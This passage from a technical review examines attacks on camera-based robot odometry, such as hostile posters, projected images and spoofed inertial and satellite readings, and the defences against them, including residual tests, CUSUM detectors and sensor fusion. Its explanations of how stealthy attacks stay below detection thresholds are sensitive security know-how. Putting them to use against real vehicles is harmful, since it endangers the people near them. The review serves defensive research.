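Masking moving objects, as DynaSLAM does, helps in ordinary traffic. In Chen and colleagues' car tests without posters, DynaSLAM's error was 7.28 metres when more than ten moving objects were nearby, compared with 10.74 metres for ORB-SLAM2. Masking gave little protection against the posters, which don't move. With fewer than five moving objects, the posters raised DynaSLAM's error from 3.14 to 15.20 metres and ORB-SLAM2's from 5.70 to 17.36 metres.

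Masking should work better against SLAMTricker's patterned truck, although Xu and colleagues report that their attacks also succeeded on DynaSLAM. A picture moving across a wall is harder to mask, because software that detects vehicles and people would treat the wall as fixed. Software that detects features with inconsistent motion must first identify the camera's motion, which it can misidentify when most of the features are hostile.

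A mask can also make an attack easier. Suppose 40 of 100 good features are on parked cars and the software removes them all. An attacker who controls features elsewhere in the scene then needs 31 of the remaining 60 for a majority, instead of 51 of 100.

ORB-SLAM already spreads its features over the image, so every attack on it also tests spreading as a defence. SLAMTricker adapts to this defence by relying on frames where the map points are clustered anyway. That restriction is some evidence that spreading works when the scene has enough texture.

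If a hostile object fills 20% of the image, giving every region an equal feature quota limits the object to 20% of the features, but only if the other regions can fill their quotas. Blank walls have too little texture for that. If only a quarter of the remaining area is usable, the object supplies half of all the features. Lowering the detection threshold in the bare regions adds features there, but they are weaker and match less reliably.

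### Adversarial training

In adversarial training, the network learns from images that an attacker has already altered. The training procedure looks for weights $w$ that keep the error small under the worst perturbation it can find:

$$\min_w\ \mathbb{E}\left[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon}L\left(f_w(x+\delta),y\right)\right].$$

If PGD takes five steps to find each perturbation, every update needs about six gradient calculations instead of one. The evidence again comes from robot-control models. *Detect and Suppress* describes a method of fine-tuning the part of the model that processes images so that clean and altered images produce similar internal values.

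Adversarial training could plausibly make a pose network such as SC-Depth less sensitive to small pixel noise. But training against changes of four brightness levels would not specifically protect the network against a printed board, which can change pixels by any amount. If the training loss measures only the error in single motions, the network could also keep a small bias in one direction, which adds little to the loss but accumulates into drift. A fair test would run a new attack on the trained network that maximizes endpoint error.

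### Certified bounds

A certificate is a mathematical proof that a network's output stays within stated limits for every input in a defined set. Even an attacker who adapts can't push the output past those limits, as long as the altered image stays within that set. For vision in moving robots, researchers have mainly studied sets of images produced by small camera movements.

The published results cover conditions far from those of odometry. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026) includes a benchmark called MetaRoom, in which a network must keep giving an image the same label, out of 20, as the camera moves. The images are 32 by 56 pixels, and the movements include a shift of 0.01 mm and a rotation of 0.00025°. A robot that travels at half a metre per second and takes ten images a second moves 5 cm between frames, which is 5,000 times that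 shift.

*Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies* (2026) computes tighter limits on how pixel values change as the camera moves and applies them to a network that recognizes runways. It still describes robustness to camera motion as an open problem. *Certifying Robustness of Learning-Based Keypoint Detection and Pose Estimation Methods* (2024) certifies networks that output keypoints and poses, a task closer to odometry than runway recognition is. It covers changes such as brightness, weather and motion blur, but not changes of viewpoint.

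These certificates also address a different problem, because a classifier's label should stay the same when the camera moves slightly, whereas an odometry estimate should change by exactly the camera's motion. A useful certificate for odometry would bound the error in the estimated motion when part of the image is hostile.

Such a limit would have to be extremely tight, because a guarantee about drift must cover the case where every error points the same way. If each step is one metre, guaranteeing a sideways error of at most one metre after a straight kilometre requires a heading error below about 0.0001° per step. A certified limit of 0.01° per step would still allow a sideways error of 87 metres.

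### What a false alarm costs

Most of these defences discard or downweight features, sometimes including good ones. If the errors of individual features are independent, the random error in each estimated motion is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of features, so discarding three quarters of the features doubles the error. In the earlier example of a straight kilometre with independent heading errors, the typical drift would rise from 3.2 to 6.4 metres.

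Losing all the features on one side of the image can be worse, because the software may not be able to tell a small rotation from a sideways movement using only the features that remain. The resulting error can keep the same direction for as long as the software ignores that side. If too few features remain, the system loses tracking.

False alarms matter more when attacks are rare. Suppose one place in 1,000 has a hostile poster, and the texture detector catches 95% of them, as measured in tests. Suppose also that its false-alarm rate is 5%, the highest that the test results comfortably allow. About 50 of every 51 alarms would then be false. On KITTI 07, the defence reduced ORB-SLAM3's error under attack by 10.35 metres. If each false alarm added 20 centimetres of error, that gain would be cancelled when averaged over all places. An operator might still accept this trade-off, because one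 large error near a wall can do more damage than many small ones.

An attacker who knows the detector could also cause false alarms. A pattern that looks suspicious but matches correctly would make the system downweight good features around it, and the attacker could place it where the scene has few other good features. None of the tests of these detectors included such an attack.

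## Checking the camera against other sensors

A picture sliding across a wall can make a stationary camera appear to turn, but a gyroscope on the same robot still measures no rotation. Visual-inertial odometry combines data from the two sensors, so it has the information needed to detect the conflict. Whether it does depends on how quickly the false motion grows and on which sensor the software corrects.

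### Predicting each measurement

An inertial sensor measures rotation with gyroscopes and acceleration with accelerometers, typically a few hundred times a second. The software adds up the readings between two images to predict the camera's new pose, then uses the new image to correct the prediction. Many systems do this with an extended Kalman filter, which estimates position, velocity and orientation, along with the uncertainty of each. The filter also estimates the sensor's biases, which are small offsets in its readings that change slowly as the sensor warms up or ages.

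The difference between a measurement $y$ and its predicted value $\hat y$ is the residual $r=y-\hat y$. The filter divides it by the expected error, described by the covariance matrix $C$, and rejects the measurement if

$$r^{\top}C^{-1}r>\eta .$$

*Predictable by Design, Vulnerable by Nature* (Kim, Narendran and colleagues, 2024) describes this as a standard test that the flight controller PX4 also uses. For a single number with standard deviation $\sigma$, setting $\eta$ to 9 rejects anything more than $3\sigma$ from the prediction. If the errors are normally distributed, the test also rejects 0.27% of genuine measurements, or about one every 12 seconds at 30 images a second.

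When the filter rejects a measurement, it continues with its prediction alone. The prediction becomes less certain over time, so the test becomes more lenient. Suppose a camera measures position against a map to within 0.1 metres, and the filter's position and velocity estimates are uncertain by 0.1 metres and 0.1 metres per second. At first, the filter rejects any camera position more than 0.42 metres from the prediction. After five seconds of rejections, the limit is about 1.6 metres. An attacker who holds a false camera position 1.5 metres from the prediction would fail the test at first but pass it five seconds later.

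### A slow bias and a sudden jump

The test checks each frame separately, so it catches jumps much more easily than slow drift. If an attack adds a constant bias of half a standard deviation to every residual, about 99.4% of frames still pass the three-standard-deviation test, compared with 99.7% without an attack.

Averaging the residuals makes the bias easier to detect. If the residuals are independent, the average of $n$ of them has a standard deviation of $\sigma/\sqrt n$. For 36 residuals that is $\sigma/6$, so the expected average of $0.5\sigma$ is exactly at the threshold of three standard deviations, and the test catches the attack about half the time. With 100 residuals, the expected average is five standard deviations from zero, and the test catches the attack about 98% of the time.

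| Constant bias | Frames that pass individually | Frames until the expected average reaches the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| $0.1\sigma$ | 99.7% | 900 (30 s) |
| $0.5\sigma$ | 99.4% | 36 (1.2 s) |
| $1\sigma$ | 97.7% | 9 (0.3 s) |
| $6\sigma$ | 0.1% | 1 |

If $\sigma$ is 0.02° for each one-metre step, the constant 0.01° error that displaced the end of a straight kilometre by 87 metres is $\sigma/2$. After 36 steps, the sideways error is only 12 centimetres, so an averaging test could stop the attack long before it did much harm.

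Real residuals are correlated because neighbouring frames share features and blur. If each error persists for nine frames, 36 frames contain only about four independent values, and the expected average falls to one standard deviation.

A cumulative sum, or CUSUM, avoids having to choose a window length. For errors in one direction, the detector computes

$$S_t=\max\left(0,\;S_{t-1}+\frac{r_t}{\sigma}-k\right)$$

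and raises an alarm when $S_t$ exceeds a limit. The allowance $k$ stops ordinary noise from building up, but it also delays the detection of a small bias. With $k=0.25$ and a limit of 8, independent noise alone causes an alarm about every 740 frames on average. The detector catches a bias of $0.5\sigma$ after about 29 frames on average, and one of $0.2\sigma$ after about 120. In the same example, the smaller bias would by then have pushed the estimate about half a metre sideways.

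### When the filter corrects the wrong sensor

These calculations assume that the prediction stays honest. However, the filter uses the camera to estimate the gyroscope's bias, so a false image can corrupt the prediction too. Let the true rotation rate be $\omega$, the gyroscope's bias $b$ and the filter's estimate of that bias $\hat b$. If an attack adds a constant rate $a$ to the rotation measured by the camera, the residual is

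$$r=(\omega+a)-(\omega+b-\hat b)=a-b+\hat b .$$

The filter can bring this residual to zero by setting $\hat b=b-a$. The two sensors then agree, so averaging the residual does not reveal that the estimated heading is drifting at the rate $a$.

Detection becomes a race. Suppose the residual starts at $0.5\sigma$ and shrinks exponentially with a time constant of $\tau$ frames as the filter adjusts its bias estimate. In units of its own standard deviation, the expected average over the first $n$ frames is

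$$\frac{0.5\,\tau\left(1-e^{-n/\tau}\right)}{\sqrt n},$$

which never exceeds about $0.32\sqrt\tau$. If the filter adapts with a time constant shorter than 88 frames, or about three seconds, the expected average doesn't reach the threshold for any window length. A defender could limit how fast the bias estimate may change, but a tight limit would also prevent the filter from following a real change in the sensor.

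In *Deep IMU Bias Inference for Robust Visual-Inertial Odometry with Factor Graphs* (2022), researchers took a recording from the walking robot Spot and shifted both stereo images 10 pixels left for 10 seconds. The software treated the shift as a rotation and adjusted its estimate of the gyroscope's bias to account for it. Every method's bias estimate drifted from the true value, even though all the methods had started with that value and used a loss that limits the influence of large errors.

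The researchers propose estimating the bias from the inertial data with a neural network, which gives the filter a value that the camera can't corrupt. *LBDU-VIO* (2026) tests a similar idea under a harsher distortion, a horizontal shift that ramps up in a single camera's images for five seconds out of every 15. On one EuRoC drone recording, with three runs per method, LBDU-VIO had median errors of 1.378° in orientation and 0.101 metres in position, compared with 2.181° and 0.152 metres for VIO-IPNet, another learned method.

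These tests are the closest available evidence, but nobody optimized the distortions to mislead the software or put anything in the scene. A limited search up to October 2026 found no published test of a deliberate camera attack on a visual-inertial system, so it is unknown how much an inertial sensor would reduce the errors that posters, patches or projected pictures cause. Even without an attacker, visual-inertial odometry can degrade in repetitive or poorly textured surroundings, as D'Angelo and colleagues note.

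### Comparing the motion with the vehicle's physics

Another check uses the commands sent to the motors. In *SAVIOR* (2020), Raul Quinonez and colleagues predict a vehicle's motion from its commands and a model of its physics, then add up the differences between predicted and measured motion. They call the relationships between commands and motion physical invariants, because a vehicle has to obey them whatever its sensor readings are. For example, if all of a drone's motors produce equal thrust, a sudden turn in the sensor data is suspicious.

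Kim, Narendran and colleagues tested this defence with an attack called REQUIEM. They trained neural networks to imitate a drone's state estimator from its observed inputs and outputs. They then trained another network to produce false sensor readings that push the drone off course while keeping the residuals small. REQUIEM caused deviations of tens of metres in some missions. Against SAVIOR, it pushed the drone up to 2.5 metres off course without detection. SAVIOR therefore seems to limit hidden attacks rather than prevent them, and a 2.5-metre deviation exceeds the width of the corridor where Chen and colleagues' robot hit the wall.

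The result is only indirect evidence about cameras. Kim, Narendran and colleagues left the camera out because they assumed fog, smoke or darkness, and their attacker alters readings inside the drone's software. Someone who puts up a poster can't observe the residuals and would find it harder to keep them small.

Accelerometers are also poor at detecting slow movement. A drone that accelerates steadily from rest to 0.3 metres per second over half a minute drifts 4.5 metres, but its acceleration is only 0.01 m/s². An error of 0.06° in the estimated tilt has the same effect, because a small part of gravity is then mistaken for sideways acceleration. Once the drone drifts at a constant velocity, there is no acceleration to measure.

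### Falsifying all the sensors together

Khazraei, Pfister and Pajic (2022), in *Attacks on Perception-Based Control Systems*, study how far an attacker can go without any detector noticing. They call an attack $\epsilon$-stealthy if no detector can raise its alarm rate under attack more than $\epsilon$ above its false-alarm rate. Let $P$ be the probability distribution of all the sensor data without an attack and $Q$ the distribution with one. The attack is $\epsilon$-stealthy if

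$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(Q\,\|\,P)\le\log\frac{1}{1-\epsilon^2},$$

where $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how much the distributions differ. With $\epsilon=0.05$, a detector with 5% false alarms would raise an alarm at most 10% of the time under attack.

The attacker replaces the images and other readings with those the vehicle would produce at a false state $x-s$, where $x$ is the true state. The controller steers the false state back to normal, leaving the real vehicle off by $s$. The offset must grow according to the vehicle's dynamics so that each false reading is consistent with the one before. For a linear system, this means $s_{t+1}=As_t$.

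In a simulated car travelling at 25 metres per second, the attack starts with an offset of one millimetre and a heading error of 0.057°. According to the team's equations, the offset grows by 2.5 centimetres a second and reaches 0.75 metres after 30 seconds. Over 1,000 runs, neither a chi-squared test nor CUSUM raised more alarms during the attack than before it. The sign of the initial offset determined whether the car drifted left or right of the lane centre.

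A good controller can make such an attack easier to hide, because the faster it returns the false state to normal, the more the false data resemble an ordinary drive. The attack is easier to detect when the attacker estimates the vehicle's true state poorly.

The attacker in the theory knows the vehicle's dynamics and can replace both the images and the other sensor data. Khazraei and colleagues expect this to require access to the software. In a later paper, *Stealthy Perception-based Attacks on Unmanned Aerial Vehicles* (2023), Khazraei, Meng and Pajic argue that falsifying only a drone's images would probably be detected, because its real movement shows up in its other sensors. Their attack therefore moves and resizes a landing marker in the image and alters the satellite and inertial readings to match. They tested it only in simulation.

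Their argument is weaker for odometry. A marker of known size gives the drone a fixed reference for its position, but a camera and an inertial sensor measure neither absolute position nor compass heading, so an error already in the trajectory may not conflict with later readings.

### When fusion contains an error

Combining sensors reduces an error only if the honest sensor has enough weight. Suppose a camera and a second sensor both measure position, with standard deviations $\sigma_c$ and $\sigma_r$. The best combination passes on this share of the camera's error:

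$$w=\frac{\sigma_r^2}{\sigma_c^2+\sigma_r^2}.$$

If the camera's stated uncertainty is 0.1 metres and a satellite receiver's is 1 metre, the camera's weight $w$ is 0.99. A false shift of 2 metres in the camera's position is two standard deviations from the satellite position, so it passes the test and moves the combined estimate by 1.98 metres. If the second sensor is also accurate to 0.1 metres, the difference is 14 standard deviations and the test detects it. The software still needs a third source, or some other evidence, to determine which sensor is wrong.

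*SoK: How Sensor Attacks Disrupt Autonomous Vehicles* (Zhang, Luo and colleagues, 2025) reviews 121 papers and traces how the error from each attack could move through a vehicle's software. In its analysis, an error gets through sensor fusion only if the attacked sensor dominates the result. Filters also tend to correct brief errors, so the attacker usually has to sustain the error over many frames. Some attackers who target satellite positioning wait until the other sensors are uncertain, when the false position carries more weight.

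Sensor fusion can spread an error to sensors the attacker never touched. Some vehicles use satellite positioning to correct lidar scans for the vehicle's movement, so a false position distorts the lidar data. In an experiment on recorded driving data, researchers shifted the vehicle's estimated position by less than a metre, and the prediction software wrongly forecast that another car would accelerate towards the vehicle.

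Only four of the review's 59 attacks on object detection or localization were tested against a system with sensor fusion. Fusion has protected vehicles against single-sensor attacks in some benchmarks, but its protection against most published attacks is only assumed.

### Wheels, lidar and satellites

The best reference depends on the false motion.

| Reference | False camera motion it could expose | Main weakness |
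|---|---|---|
| Gyroscope | Sudden or fast rotation | The filter may absorb a steady error as bias |
| Wheel odometry | Movement while the vehicle stands still | Wheels slip, and drones have none |
| Lidar | Movement relative to nearby walls and objects | Smooth corridors, false laser pulses |
| Satellite positioning | Accumulated position error | No signal indoors, jamming, false signals |

Wheel odometry should work well against the red-light attack that Xu and colleagues describe. In the earlier example, a slow slide of the image could look like 4.3 metres of sideways movement, although the car's wheels hadn't turned. Freezing the pose while the wheels are still would block the attack. Once the car drives off, wheel odometry still provides a check on the distance travelled, but wheel slip makes it less reliable in turns.

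Lidar measures distance with laser pulses, so a printed pattern or moving picture on a flat wall has little effect on the shape it records. But in a smooth corridor, lidar records the same shape all along the walls, so it can't confirm how far the robot has moved. Attackers can also send false pulses. According to Zhang, Luo and colleagues, defences in newer sensors, such as randomized pulse timing, and the limited range of angles make this harder.

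Satellite positioning is the only reference in the table that measures absolute position. With an accuracy of one metre and a detection threshold of three metres, it would detect the constant heading error of 0.01° per metre after about 185 metres of travel. That might be soon enough on an open road but not beside a wall.

The limited search found no tests of wheel odometry, lidar or satellite positioning as a defence against attacks on camera-based odometry. Given what these sensors measure, they could plausibly offer protection, but how much is unknown.

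### When the second sensor is missing or under attack

Small drones often have few other sensors to check the camera against. Sharifi, Ghazanfari and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey of Security Challenges and Solutions for UAS Traffic Management (UTM)*, report that most navigate by GPS alone for tasks such as following waypoints, and only some add inertial navigation. Civilian GPS signals are unencrypted, which makes them easier to fake. If a drone switches to its camera when it loses the satellite signal, an attacker who jams the signal also removes the best check on the camera.

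Attackers can interfere with inertial sensors too. Sound at the right frequency makes the sensors' tiny moving parts vibrate, and the sensors register the vibration as motion. *False Reality* (2025) simulates such errors in recorded data for ORB-SLAM, VINS-Mono and Kimera-VIO and finds that slower fluctuations do more damage. A gyroscope error that swings between plus and minus 0.4 radians per second once a second moves the integrated angle up to 3.6° either side of its average. If each full swing takes ten seconds, the angle moves up to 36° either side.

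*Siren Song* (2025), a study of virtual-reality headsets, added a constant error to the accelerometer data of another EuRoC recording. An error of 1 m/s² shifted the trajectory estimated by OpenVINS but left its shape intact. Without a camera, the same error would add 1,800 metres of position error in a minute, so the images prevented most of that drift. At 2 m/s², the OpenVINS estimate drifted without limit, whereas ORB-SLAM3 lost tracking and reset its pose to the origin.

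Neither study attacked the camera and the inertial sensor at the same time. To do so from outside, an attacker would have to match the false image motion closely to the false inertial readings in timing and size. Zhang, Luo and colleagues note that acoustic attacks need precise alignment and a source close to the sensor, which makes a combined attack even harder on a moving vehicle.

### Recovering after an alarm

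A system that rejects its camera has to rely on its remaining sensors. If it has only an inertial sensor, a constant acceleration error of 0.01 m/s² adds 12.5 centimetres of position error in five seconds and half a metre in ten. A ground robot can use those first seconds to stop, but a drone has to land unless it has another way to hold its position.

A late alarm makes this fallback worse. If the attack has already shifted the gyroscope's estimated bias by 0.3° per second, the heading continues to drift by 3° every ten seconds after the filter rejects the camera. The 2022 study on Spot also tried holding the bias estimates constant while the images were blacked out, but after an attack this could preserve a wrong value. A safer recovery would return to a bias estimate saved before the residuals began to shift, and wait for an independent reference to confirm the camera's motion estimates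 before using the camera again.
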